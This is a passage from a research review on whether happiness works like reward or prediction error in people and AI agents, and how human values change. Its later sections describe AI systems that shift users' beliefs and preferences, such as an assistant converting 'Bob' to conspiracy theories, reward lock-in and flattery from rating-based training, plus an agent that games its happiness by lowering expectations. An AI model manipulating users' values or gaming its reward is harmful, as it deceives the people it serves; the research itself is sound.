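In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 people and published their main analysis plan in advance. All three weights were again positive, prediction errors again counted for more than expected value, and the equation accounted for 54% of the variation. But when they compared nine possible equations person by person, the original was best for only 26% of people. For 20%, the best equation used only the results and left out expectations.

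In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more than 1,000 people play a version of the game. Prediction errors outweighed expected value in all four groups, including a clinical one. People with more of the symptoms specific to depression reacted less to prediction errors, while those with more of the symptoms specific to anxiety reacted slightly more. Both associations were weak, and the one with anxiety became clear only when the researchers combined three groups. Still, the results suggest that people don't all share one happiness function.

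Forbes and Bennett (2023) found less support for the theory in two online experiments with 300 people. Once they allowed for the amount of money people received, disappointments affected how people felt but pleasant surprises didn't. Even disappointments mattered only when people had chosen freely and didn't see what the other option would have paid. Rutledge and colleagues had separated rewards from expectations in one of their experiments and found that both mattered, but they didn't test good and bad surprises separately in that analysis. There is therefore stronger evidence that disappointments affect happiness than that good and bad surprises both do.

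People's happiness also depends on other people's results. In the two experiments of *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, players' own latest winnings accounted for 16% and 20% of the variation in their happiness, and their partners' winnings for 5% and 6%. An equation that includes only the player's own money omits the effect of the partner's winnings.

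### Happiness as a prediction error

Daswani and Leike's definition for artificial agents is simpler than the equation from the gambling game. An agent's happiness at step $t$ is

$$H_t = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(h_t) - \hat{V}(h_{t-1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, $\hat{V}$ is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come, and $\gamma$ is again the discount rate. Reinforcement learning algorithms also use the quantity defined by this formula to correct their estimates.

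Suppose a woman goes fishing. The climb to the lake costs her 1 point, and at the top she can see at once whether there are fish. If there are, she catches one, worth 10 points. She knows that there are fish half the time, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. After the climb, her prospects are worth 0.9 × (half of 10) = 4.5. At home, they are worth −1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 3.05. On a good day, the three steps go like this:

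| Step | Reward | Expected before | Expected after | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She climbs the hill | −1 | 3.05 | 4.5 | −1 + 4.05 − 3.05 = 0 |
| She sees fish | 0 | 4.5 | 10 | 0 + 9 − 4.5 = +4.5 |
| She catches one | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

On a good day, all her happiness comes when she sees the fish, a step that brings no reward. Catching it earns 10 points but no happiness, because by then she is sure of the catch. On a bad day she sees an empty lake, and her happiness is 0 + 0 − 4.5 = −4.5. Good and bad days are equally common, so her average happiness is zero.

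The same result holds for any numbers, as long as the agent's estimates are correct. $\hat{V}(h_{t-1})$ is then by definition the average of $r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(h_t)$, so the difference between the two is zero on average, whatever the agent does and however much reward it gets. A fisherwoman whose lake had fish nine days in ten would catch far more and be no happier on average, as long as she knew the odds.

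Wrong estimates make lasting happiness or unhappiness possible. Suppose the fisherwoman thinks there are fish only one day in ten, when really there are fish every other day. At the top of the hill she expects 0.9. Her happiness is then +8.1 when she sees fish and −0.9 when the lake is empty, for an average of +3.6. As she learns the true odds, she loses her pessimism and the average falls to zero. Daswani and Leike therefore trace happiness to two sources, luck and pessimism.

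The definition also separates pleasure from happiness in a way that fits some ordinary intuitions. Daswani and Leike imagine Alice, who joins a trial without knowing whether she will get a placebo or a drug that gives pleasure at first but harms people later. The injection feels wonderful, so her reward is high, but she is unhappy because she now knows she got the drug.

They also have a formal reason for the definition. Adding 10 to every reward in a task with no end point leaves the best actions unchanged, as raising the aspiration level did for Dubey and colleagues' agents. The change would make the agent much happier if happiness were reward, but if happiness is prediction error, the agent is exactly as happy as before once its expectations have adjusted.

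### The comparison with plain reward

Using data from the phone game that Rutledge gave them, Daswani and Leike tested their definition on 17,658 players, leaving out people who gave the same rating every time. They assumed that players expected future choices to yield the average of what they had received so far. They also tested a version in which losses lower happiness more than equal gains raise it, and a rival theory in which happiness is just the total of rewards, with recent ones counting more. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and reported happiness, and the share of variation each theory accounts for in the median player.

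| Theory of happiness | Average correlation | Share of variation (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.56 | 27% |
| Prediction error, with losses weighing more | 0.60 | 39% |
| The equation of Rutledge and colleagues | 0.60 | 36% |
| Plain cumulative reward | 0.59 | 35% |

Daswani and Leike call this "inconclusive", and they are right. Plain reward does better than their basic definition and almost as well as the equation from the gambling game. Their definition comes out slightly ahead when it allows for losses, but they didn't give plain reward the same adjustment, so the comparison isn't fair.

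They attribute this to the design of the game. An average choice was worth only 5.5 points, while a single choice could win or lose up to 220. When people expect roughly nothing, a better-than-expected result is nearly the same as a good one. A better test would give people large, predictable rewards and check whether their happiness fell back. That would be closer to a lasting rise in income, for which the evidence comes from surveys rather than games.

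### What a prediction error is for

If human happiness is a prediction error, it corresponds to the signal that corrects an agent's estimates, not to the agent's objective.

Prediction error and reward are more closely related than that makes them sound, though. Add up an agent's happiness over its life, discounting later steps, and suppose that its estimates never change. Each step's new expectation cancels against the next step's old one, so only the very first expectation is left:

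$$\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} H_t = \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} r_t - \hat{V}(h_0)$$

On the fisherwoman's good day, for example, her discounted happiness is 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. Her discounted reward is −1 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1, which is 4.05 more than the 3.05 she expected at home. The first expectation is the same whatever an agent goes on to do, so for an agent with fixed expectations, a plan that brings more total reward also brings more total happiness.

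Happiness differs from reward because expectations can change, and an agent that wanted happiness could get it by expecting less. If an agent's rewards are never below 0 and it fixes its estimate at −10 whatever happens, its happiness at every step is $r_t$ − 9 + 10, or $r_t$ + 1. It is therefore always happy, even if every reward is 0, but it can no longer use its estimates to work out which actions are better. Daswani and Leike conclude that an agent that tried to maximise its own happiness would no longer be a reinforcement learner.

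People do sometimes lower their hopes to protect their feelings, but hardly anyone makes a life's work of it. Most would rather have the better job and get used to it than keep the worse one and be pleasantly surprised. That is how one would expect people to behave if they pursued something else and happiness helped to keep their estimates accurate. (Dubey and colleagues' simulated agents show that a designer can also put a signal of this kind into the reward itself, and that it can help.)

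*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) tested the link with learning more directly. In the study, 75 players bet on races between two cars. The screen showed each car's prize, which changed at random, but players had to learn from experience which car tended to win. The prize therefore mattered when they chose a car but didn't help them predict which one would win.

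The players used both kinds of information when they bet, but their happiness followed how surprising it was that their car won or lost and had little to do with the size of the prize. If a player thought their car had an 80% chance of winning, a win was a surprise of +0.2 and a loss a surprise of −0.8, whatever the prize. When the better car stayed the same throughout, these surprises accounted for 50% of the variation in happiness, compared with 38% for surprises calculated with the prize included.

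This is some of the best evidence that happiness isn't the quantity people maximise, because the players clearly wanted bigger prizes but weren't much happier when they won them. It is weaker evidence that happiness is the learning signal. An equation that counted only wins and losses fit people's happiness about as well as one that included expectations. When the better car kept switching, people learned about three times as fast, but their happiness reflected about as many past races as before. The people whose happiness reacted most to surprises also weren't the fastest learners. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* proposes a related idea, that mood reflects the cumulative effect of unexpected outcomes. A good mood would then be a sign that things are getting better, and could be useful without correcting any estimate.

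### Wanting without liking

In a simple artificial agent, the reward signal marks an outcome as good and, through the value function, leads the agent to seek it again. These two functions seem inseparable in the agent, but experimenters can separate them in animals.

*Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) divides reward into three processes: liking (the pleasure itself), wanting (the pull towards a reward) and learning. Researchers measure liking in rats by watching their faces. Rats, like newborn babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one.

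Many neuroscientists used to think that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall the experiments that changed their minds. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate, drank or pursued anything on their own. But when researchers put a sweet solution in the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as usual. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more but didn't appear to enjoy it more.

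People show a similar split between wanting and liking. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, give chocolate and vanilla milkshakes normal ratings even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the drug L-DOPA raises dopamine in healthy people but doesn't raise their ratings of pleasure. After a dose of amphetamine, the size of the dopamine surge is only weakly related to how much people like the drug, and more strongly related to how much they want another dose.

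In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they still pressed the cocaine button more often and insisted they had sampled the two equally.

These findings also count against the idea that happiness is a prediction error. Dopamine neurons are the best-known carriers of reward prediction errors in the brain. If happiness were that signal, a drug that raises dopamine should make people happier. Rutledge and colleagues mention that such a drug leaves overall mood unchanged, and suggest that dopamine may only alter how mood responds to particular events. They also tested whether activity in the striatum, which receives dopamine, mediated the effect of wins and losses on happiness, and found no statistically reliable evidence that it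 did. So prediction-error equations describe happiness fairly well, but happiness doesn't seem to be the brain signal that best fits them.

Wanting and liking normally go together. Most of the clearest cases in which they separate involve drugs, disease or brain damage, but these cases show that either can fail without the other. An artificial agent with a value function can fail in a similar way. If something raised its estimate of one action's value and kept it high, the agent would keep choosing that action even if the reward were zero.

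### Levers and electrodes

Olds and Milner discovered that rats would work to electrically stimulate certain parts of their own brains. In the experiments that *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reviews, rats ran uphill over hurdles and put up with electric shocks to their feet to reach the lever that delivered the stimulation. Some pressed it for 24 hours or more, until they dropped from exhaustion. *Dopamine and Beyond* adds that rats choose the stimulation over food and water.

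Writers on AI often treat these rats as the model of an agent that has gained control of its own reward. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* disputes the best-known part of the story, that the rewarding effect overrides the need to eat. In that study, rats received continuous stimulation of the same pathway for up to six weeks. They lost some weight at first, then began to regain it while the stimulation continued. But they didn't have to do anything to get the stimulation, so although the result shows that stimulation doesn't put a rat off its food, it doesn't show that a rat would leave the lever to eat.

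The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a few patients buttons that stimulated their own brains. *Scientific American*'s "New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain" describes one patient, B-19, a 24-year-old whom Heath was trying to cure of depression and of his attraction to men. He pressed the button about 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the session ended. Heath reported that the patient felt "pleasure, alertness, and warmth".

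How much such patients enjoyed the stimulation is disputed. *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, an online essay, says that the transcripts mostly show people wanting more stimulation but not liking it, with a few exceptions, and that some felt an unpleasant nervousness. Berridge and Kringelbach also think that the classic "pleasure electrodes" may not have produced pleasure. Each burst of stimulation makes a rat want the next one more, which would keep it pressing the lever whether or not it enjoyed any of them. Counting presses can't show whether the stimulation was pleasant, because either strong wanting or strong pleasure would produce 1,500 presses.

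### Choosing the less happy option

People also choose options they think will make them less happy in calm, ordinary decisions. In 2012 the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues published surveys in which people imagined a choice, then said which option they would take and which would make them happier. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep, and one that paid $140,000 and allowed six.

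The two answers matched 83% of the time on average, which supports the view that people pursue happiness. But the mismatches weren't just random. When people's answers about the two jobs differed, they usually said they would take the money even though they expected to be happier with the sleep. How people expected each option to affect their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped to explain their choices, beyond how happy they expected to be.

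In Kahneman's cold-water experiment, people chose the worse trial because they misremembered it. Benjamin's respondents instead chose options that they themselves predicted would make them less happy, so faulty memory doesn't explain their choices. But those choices were hypothetical, and people who say they would take a well-paid job may not take it. Someone who thinks people choose what makes them happy could also broaden "happiness" to include purpose and family. That definition would fit the choices better, but it would no longer describe a feeling that could serve as a reward signal.

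### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick devised a purer case, a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, and that this shows they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

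Most people do refuse. In a 2014 study by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 84% of students answered no to Nozick's question. If people maximised expected happiness and believed the machine would work, nearly all should have said yes.

The main objection is that people tend to prefer whatever they already have. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard turned the question round in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and that they could now leave it for reality. If contact with reality were what mattered most, they should have left. The share who chose to stay depended on what they heard about their real life:

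- 46% stayed if they heard nothing about it;
- 50% stayed if they were really a rich artist in Monaco;
- 87% stayed if they were really in a high-security prison.

De Brigard's groups were small, about two dozen students each, so the difference between 46% and 50% is not meaningful. The much larger gap between either figure and Weijers's 16% is. Much of the refusal in Nozick's version seems to be reluctance to give up a familiar life, including the people in it. When Weijers tried to remove this reluctance by asking people what would be best for a stranger who had already lived both ways, a little over half favoured the machine.

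Even so, about half of De Brigard's students said they would leave a life they knew for a real one they knew nothing about. Neither happiness nor attachment to the familiar explains that very well. Some may have been curious, and others may have doubted that a simulated life could stay good. Their answers on paper may also differ from what they would actually do.

Byrnes's example of the untried drug suggests that people would refuse the machine, since its pleasures have never shaped their values. The refusals therefore count against the idea that people aim at happiness above all, but people may still have learned to value friends and novels through something like reward.

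## How far human happiness and values change

If people learn their values partly through reward, they may keep learning new ones throughout life. Such changes are easy to confuse with changes in how happy people are. Suppose a woman loved dancing at twenty and loves her garden at fifty, but rates her happiness at 7 out of 10 at both ages. The sources of her happiness have changed, but not its level. Her sister, who has always cared most about her family, is much less happy after her husband dies, although her values are the same.

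### Whether happiness returns to a baseline

The best-known evidence for hedonic adaptation, the return of happiness towards its earlier level, is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978). It compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the people who had not won, and took less pleasure in everyday events. Many psychologists concluded that people get used to almost anything.

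The study was too small to support that. With 22 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.6 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a real gain in happiness. The accident victims were also clearly less happy than the comparison group. In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) used the original figures to calculate a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large.

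Diener and colleagues accept that adaptation happens but argue that it is often incomplete. They rely mainly on surveys that question the same people year after year. In a 17-year German survey, 24% of people had a significantly different level of happiness in the last five years than in the first five, and 9% had moved by about two standard deviations or more. How far people adapted depended on what had happened to them:

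- **Marriage** made people happier for a short time, after which they returned to their earlier level.
- **The death of a spouse** lowered life satisfaction for about eight years, and even then the recovery was not quite complete.
- **Divorce and losing a job** were followed by long-lasting changes.
- **Severe disability** lowered life satisfaction by 1.2 standard deviations among people certified as fully disabled. Researchers followed disabled people for an average of seven years afterwards and saw very little recovery.

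The finding on marriage may not hold up, since *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (2026) cites later work that found lasting changes after marriage.

Diener and colleagues also doubt that each person has a single baseline. In an Australian survey, people's life satisfaction ratings had a correlation of 0.61 when taken two years apart and 0.43 when taken eight years apart. For unpleasant emotions, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.48 respectively. A person's tendency to feel bad may therefore be more constant than their opinion of their life.

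Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, ran a much better test of how winning money affects people. They surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and got 3,362 responses. They compared only players whose prizes differed by chance, published their analysis plan before seeing the answers, and did not mention lotteries in the invitation. A prize of $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, with no sign that the effect faded. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, $1 million would raise life satisfaction by 0.37 standard deviations, which the 1978 study would probably have missed.

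Lindqvist and colleagues found a smaller effect on how happy the same people said they were, and could not distinguish it from zero. The winners may have felt happier at first and got used to the money within five years, or the money may never have made much difference to how they felt. Either way, they continued to judge their lives to be better, largely because they were more satisfied with their finances.

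In Rayo and Becker's model, happiness depends on a reference point that adjusts fully to whatever a person can expect. The model fits lottery winners' feelings fairly well but fits disability badly, because a reference point that always adjusted fully would leave no lasting loss of happiness. A happiness function of this kind can therefore describe only some of the things people care about.

### How much people's values change

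Psychologists usually measure values with questionnaires based on the work of Shalom Schwartz, which ask how important people find things like security, success, pleasure and helping others. Schwartz sorts these values into four groups. Openness to change covers independence and excitement, and its opposite, conservation, covers security, conformity and tradition. Self-enhancement covers power and achievement, and its opposite, self-transcendence, covers concern for other people and for nature.

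Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. The researchers ranked nine values by importance for each person in both years. The average correlation between a person's two rankings was 0.61, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was 0.48 for Millennials, the youngest group, and 0.64 for baby boomers.

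Leijen and colleagues also checked whether the people who cared most about a value in 2008 still cared most about it in 2020. Averaged over the nine values, the correlation between people's answers in those two years was 0.44. The correlation after just one year was already down to 0.53. Few people can have changed their values that much in a year, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation probably comes from passing moods, careless answers and crude questions. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives about 0.83, a rough estimate of what the 12-year correlation would be without that noise.

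The German evidence is similar. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46. On a scale from 0 to 8, the importance they gave to conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16, or a little under 0.4 standard deviations. Self-transcendence rose from 6.19 to 6.41. Openness to change dipped during their thirties and then recovered. In a second survey of 19,566 people from the general population, all four groups of values changed up to the age of 40.

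Over 40% of the variation in the activists' answers came from the same people answering differently at different times. Steady trends explained only about 3% to 5.5% of the variation, so most of the change in people's answers had no lasting direction.

*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024) identifies only these Dutch and German projects as having followed adults' values over a large part of life. Both countries were rich and peaceful during the projects, and the values of people who live through a war or emigrate may change more.

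Moral judgements also vary over much shorter periods. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in details such as number of dependants, years on the waiting list and past crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of them came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same pair changed about 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard.

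These sessions took place within about two weeks, so changed values are unlikely to explain most of the reversals. Some people seemed to settle on a simpler rule that used fewer facts about the patients, while others switched more or less at random. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but a record of choices doesn't show whether reflection or tiredness caused a change.

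People also seem to expect too little change in themselves. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. In a smaller study of 170 people, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now.

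The comparison of values relied on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. The Dutch data also show very little change in the oldest group, so older people who expect to stay the same may be largely right. But young people probably do underestimate how much they will change. This weakens one common use of humans as a counterexample to Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, which is about agents that foresee a change in their goals. If people mostly fail to foresee such changes, the fact that they seldom resist them doesn't show that they would accept changes they foresaw.

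### Whether tastes ever really change

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that economists should treat tastes as fixed. On their account, people want "music appreciation", which they produce from time and skill. The skill grows with listening, so someone who comes to love opera has become better at enjoying it.

A person's choices can change while his utility function stays the same. Suppose a man's appreciation of an opera equals its length in hours multiplied by his skill, and an evening at home is worth 5. At twenty his skill is 1, so a three-hour opera gives him 3 and he stays at home. By forty his skill is 4, so the same opera gives him 12 and he goes.

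This version could turn out to be false. It implies that people come to love opera by listening to it, so someone who suddenly loved it after a brain injury would be a counterexample. Stigler and Becker could answer that the injury changed the person's skill, but the more often they gave answers like this, the less their theory would predict.

A sufficiently general version of the claim that people have a fixed objective can't be false, because a fixed reward can stand in for changing goals, as Gershman concedes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any way of scoring complete histories, by giving no reward until the end and then the whole score at once. But the theorem doesn't help decide how to score the histories, which is the difficult part when a person's earlier and later values conflict.

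Plans are a better test of whether values change than single choices are. On Monday, a man would rather go to Friday's party and stay sober than go and drink, so he takes a drug that makes alcohol unpleasant. On Friday, he would rather drink. He ranks the same two complete histories in opposite orders on the two days, so no fixed function over those histories can describe his preferences.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes economic models that can explain even this with a single preference, by applying it to the options a person faces as well as to what the person does. The man may always have preferred an evening with no drink on offer, because resisting a drink is unpleasant. That explanation is reasonable for alcohol, but much less so for someone who leaves instructions that nobody should obey them if they ever join a cult.

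Whether we call tastes fixed depends partly on how we describe them. When comparing people with artificial agents, it matters more whether the earlier person would have welcomed the later taste. A young man who dislikes opera would probably be glad to learn to enjoy it, whereas the Gandhi of the thought experiment refuses a pill that would make him enjoy killing. Knowing that some constant function fits an agent's whole life is also of little use to a designer if the function can be written down only after that life is over.

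### Judging a life by changing values

Changing values make it hard to know what would be good for a person. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the story to describe people who, without noticing, stop wanting what they can't have. If we judged a society by how far people get what they want, it could do well by teaching them to want little.

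Elster did not object to changes of this kind when people deliberately give up a hopeless ambition or learn from experience. To tell learning from mere adjustment, Elster looked at whether the preference reverses when the circumstances change back. Someone who prefers the country while living there, the city after moving to it, and the country again after moving back is only adjusting to each place. If they still prefer the city after moving back, they have probably learned something from living in both. This test can't be applied to the many people who never get the lost option back.

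Elster's adaptation is also different from hedonic adaptation, because it changes what people prefer rather than how they feel. A woman who can no longer walk may become almost as happy as before and still want very much to walk.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses choices that change the person who makes them. People can't know what having a first child will be like until they have one, for example, and it may change what they care about most. Under ordinary decision theory, they should choose the option with the higher expected value, but they can't work out that value, and it is unclear whether to use their present values or their future ones. Paul suggests that they ask instead whether they want to find out who they would become.

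If 90% of similar people are glad they had children, that is useful evidence about how the couple would feel. But those parents are judging by the values that parenthood gave them. Gandhi would presumably also be glad he took the pill, once it had changed his values.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose values change should score each option by the values of their past, present and future selves and choose the option with the highest weighted average. He gives past selves weight partly because the present self benefits from their sacrifices. This method at least allows a calculation, but the result depends heavily on the weights, and people can reasonably disagree about those.

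### An assistant that can change what its user wants

In Carroll and colleagues' mathematical model, a person's reward function depends on a "cognitive state", which includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and an AI system's actions can change that state.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it doesn't, he is his ordinary self. The two Bobs score the system's actions differently:

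| Action | Score from ordinary Bob | Score from conspiracist Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Show nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Each Bob applies these scores whatever state he is in. Ordinary Bob wants the system to show him no conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, and conspiracist Bob wants it to keep showing them even if he stops believing.

Suppose Bob starts as his ordinary self and each step lasts a day. Over five days, the totals depend on whose scores the system uses:

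| Whose scores count | Never show | Always show | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 50 | −500 | Never show |
| Bob as he is each day | 50 | 300 | Always show |
| Bob as he is at the end | 50 | 500 | Always show |

Scoring each day as Bob would on that day gives the system a reason to change him, though it sounds fair. Showing loses 100 points on the first day and gains 100 on each of the other four. If the system planned only two days ahead, it would leave him alone, because showing would total 0 and not showing would total 20.

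The result of Pettigrew's method depends on the weights. If the two Bobs count equally, always showing gets a score of 0 and never showing gets −225, so the system should convert Bob. It should leave him alone only if ordinary Bob has more than about 65% of the weight. Giving conspiracist Bob any weight is also strange, since he will exist only if the system creates him.

A system that relies on Bob's original preferences can stop him from changing. If he begins as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and if he loses interest, it will try to win him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Such a system can also lead a person into a life he hates. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, though it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into writing poetry and keeps him at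 it after he comes to dislike it.

A system that uses Bob's daily scores resembles Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, while one that uses his original scores resembles their realistic agent. Designers may want the realistic agent's stability in a machine, but an assistant that always judged by its user's original scores would stop the user from growing.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either allows influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious rule accepts a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, and in Bob's case no policy except doing nothing passes.

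Another example has exactly the same scores. Diana is lying tired on the sofa, scrolling through bad news, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but when she is energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her every time, even when she is tired. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that Bob's system should leave him alone, but no rule based only on the scores can give both answers.

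The result depends on counting one Bob's points the same as the other's, which is open to doubt. If conspiracist Bob's scores were a tenth as large, converting ordinary Bob would total −60 over five days, and the system would leave him alone. The system can't settle this by asking each Bob how strongly he feels, because ordinary Bob could protect himself by exaggerating how much he would hate the change, and conspiracist Bob could exaggerate in return.

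Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods resemble the rules that go wrong. Many recommendation systems learn from what people click on at each moment, which is close to using Bob's daily scores. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give after reading an answer, which is close to using Bob's final scores and may reward flattery. However, Bob and Diana are invented cases, and Carroll and colleagues don't measure how much real systems change their users.

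### Proposals for letting values change

Several researchers have argued that AI systems should allow for changing values. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, add that people can act against a value without that value having changed. An honest employee may keep quiet about something during a negotiation because a manager asks, and still care about honesty as much as before. An assistant that updated after each such compromise would wrongly infer that the employee cared less about honesty.

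Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when everyone has a personal assistant. Each person's values move towards those that suit current conditions, but the assistant also pulls them back towards its own picture of the person, which may be out of date. Leaving out chance and the influence of friends, their equations imply that when conditions change steadily, a person's values end up trailing behind by a fixed distance:

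$$\text{lag} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Let $v$ be how fast conditions change, $w$ how strongly people learn from them, $\alpha$ how strongly the assistant pulls on people, and $\lambda$ how quickly it updates its picture of them. With $v = 0.01$ and $w = 0.1$, a person without an assistant lags behind conditions by 0.1. An assistant with $\alpha = 0.2$ and a slow update rate of $\lambda = 0.05$ increases the lag to 0.5. If it updates ten times as fast, at $\lambda = 0.5$, the lag is 0.14.

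Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt to their users. That would help a person whose assistant still follows their old values, but it wouldn't help Bob, because an assistant that quickly adopted his new values would have no reason to question how he came by them. The model also includes a best set of values for the conditions, and measures people's success by how close their values are to it. Tomašev and colleagues say that this isn't meant as ethical advice and that resisting what society expects is sometimes a moral duty.

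The influence they worry about is real, at least for beliefs. In an experiment they cite, short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would welcome that result, but AI systems could presumably also strengthen such beliefs.

Kanwal and Tran go further and argue that alignment should mainly be about how AI systems influence the way people's preferences develop. They divide preferences into four layers: passing wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. An assistant could then refuse to satisfy a passing want for the sake of a commitment, as Diana's trainer does. They propose that changes in preferences should be coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and that the person should endorse them on reflection.

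These conditions would rule out many bad cases, but requiring reflection may not separate Diana from Bob. Conspiracist Bob might think hard about his new beliefs and endorse them because he learned from the conspiracy theories which sources to trust. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose, and that few people object to all such efforts. Those efforts are mostly public, so people who dislike them can argue back. But when a private assistant slowly changes one person's mind, that person may be the only one able to object.

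## Whether trained AI systems keep their objectives

Unlike people, most language models do not keep learning from their conversations. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Training sets its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers usually leave the weights unchanged after releasing the model, so an hour-long argument with one user does not affect how the model responds to the next.

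Developers adjust the weights so that the model scores well on an objective function, but they don't store that function in the model. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent has a utility function and uses it to score each possible future. A language model has only a rule for what to write next:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$$

This is the probability of output $a$, given the weights $\theta$ and the context $c$. The context is all the text the model receives as input: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, and whatever the model has read or written during the task. While $\theta$ stays fixed, the model's behaviour can change only through changes in $c$ or chance in picking the output.

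Saying that such a model "keeps its objective" can therefore mean several things. It might make the same choices in different situations, stick to a goal through a long task, or follow a rule when other agents break it. It might also keep what it learned when developers train it further, which is the only one of these cases where its weights change.

### Rankings that are consistent until the setting changes

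Large models answer questions about what they prefer much as an agent with a utility function would. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these, presented in both orders, and then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their formula, the utility of an outcome $x$ varies around an average $m_x$ with variance $v_x$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divide the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

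$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The chance that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is the area under a standard normal curve below $z$. If $x$ averages 1 and $y$ averages 0, each with a variance of 0.5, then $z$ is 1 and the model should pick $x$ about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller, on a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had them on less than 1%. They also valued gambles at close to the average value of the possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

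Developers probably did not intend all of these preferences. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. Larger models also had more similar rankings, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlap in the models' training text.

The rankings held up when the questions were reworded or translated, but those tests always asked the question on its own. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices within a larger task. The model had to choose A or B to complete a piece of writing, such as a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. Across 1.2 million choices, the type of task changed the answers far more than rewording did.

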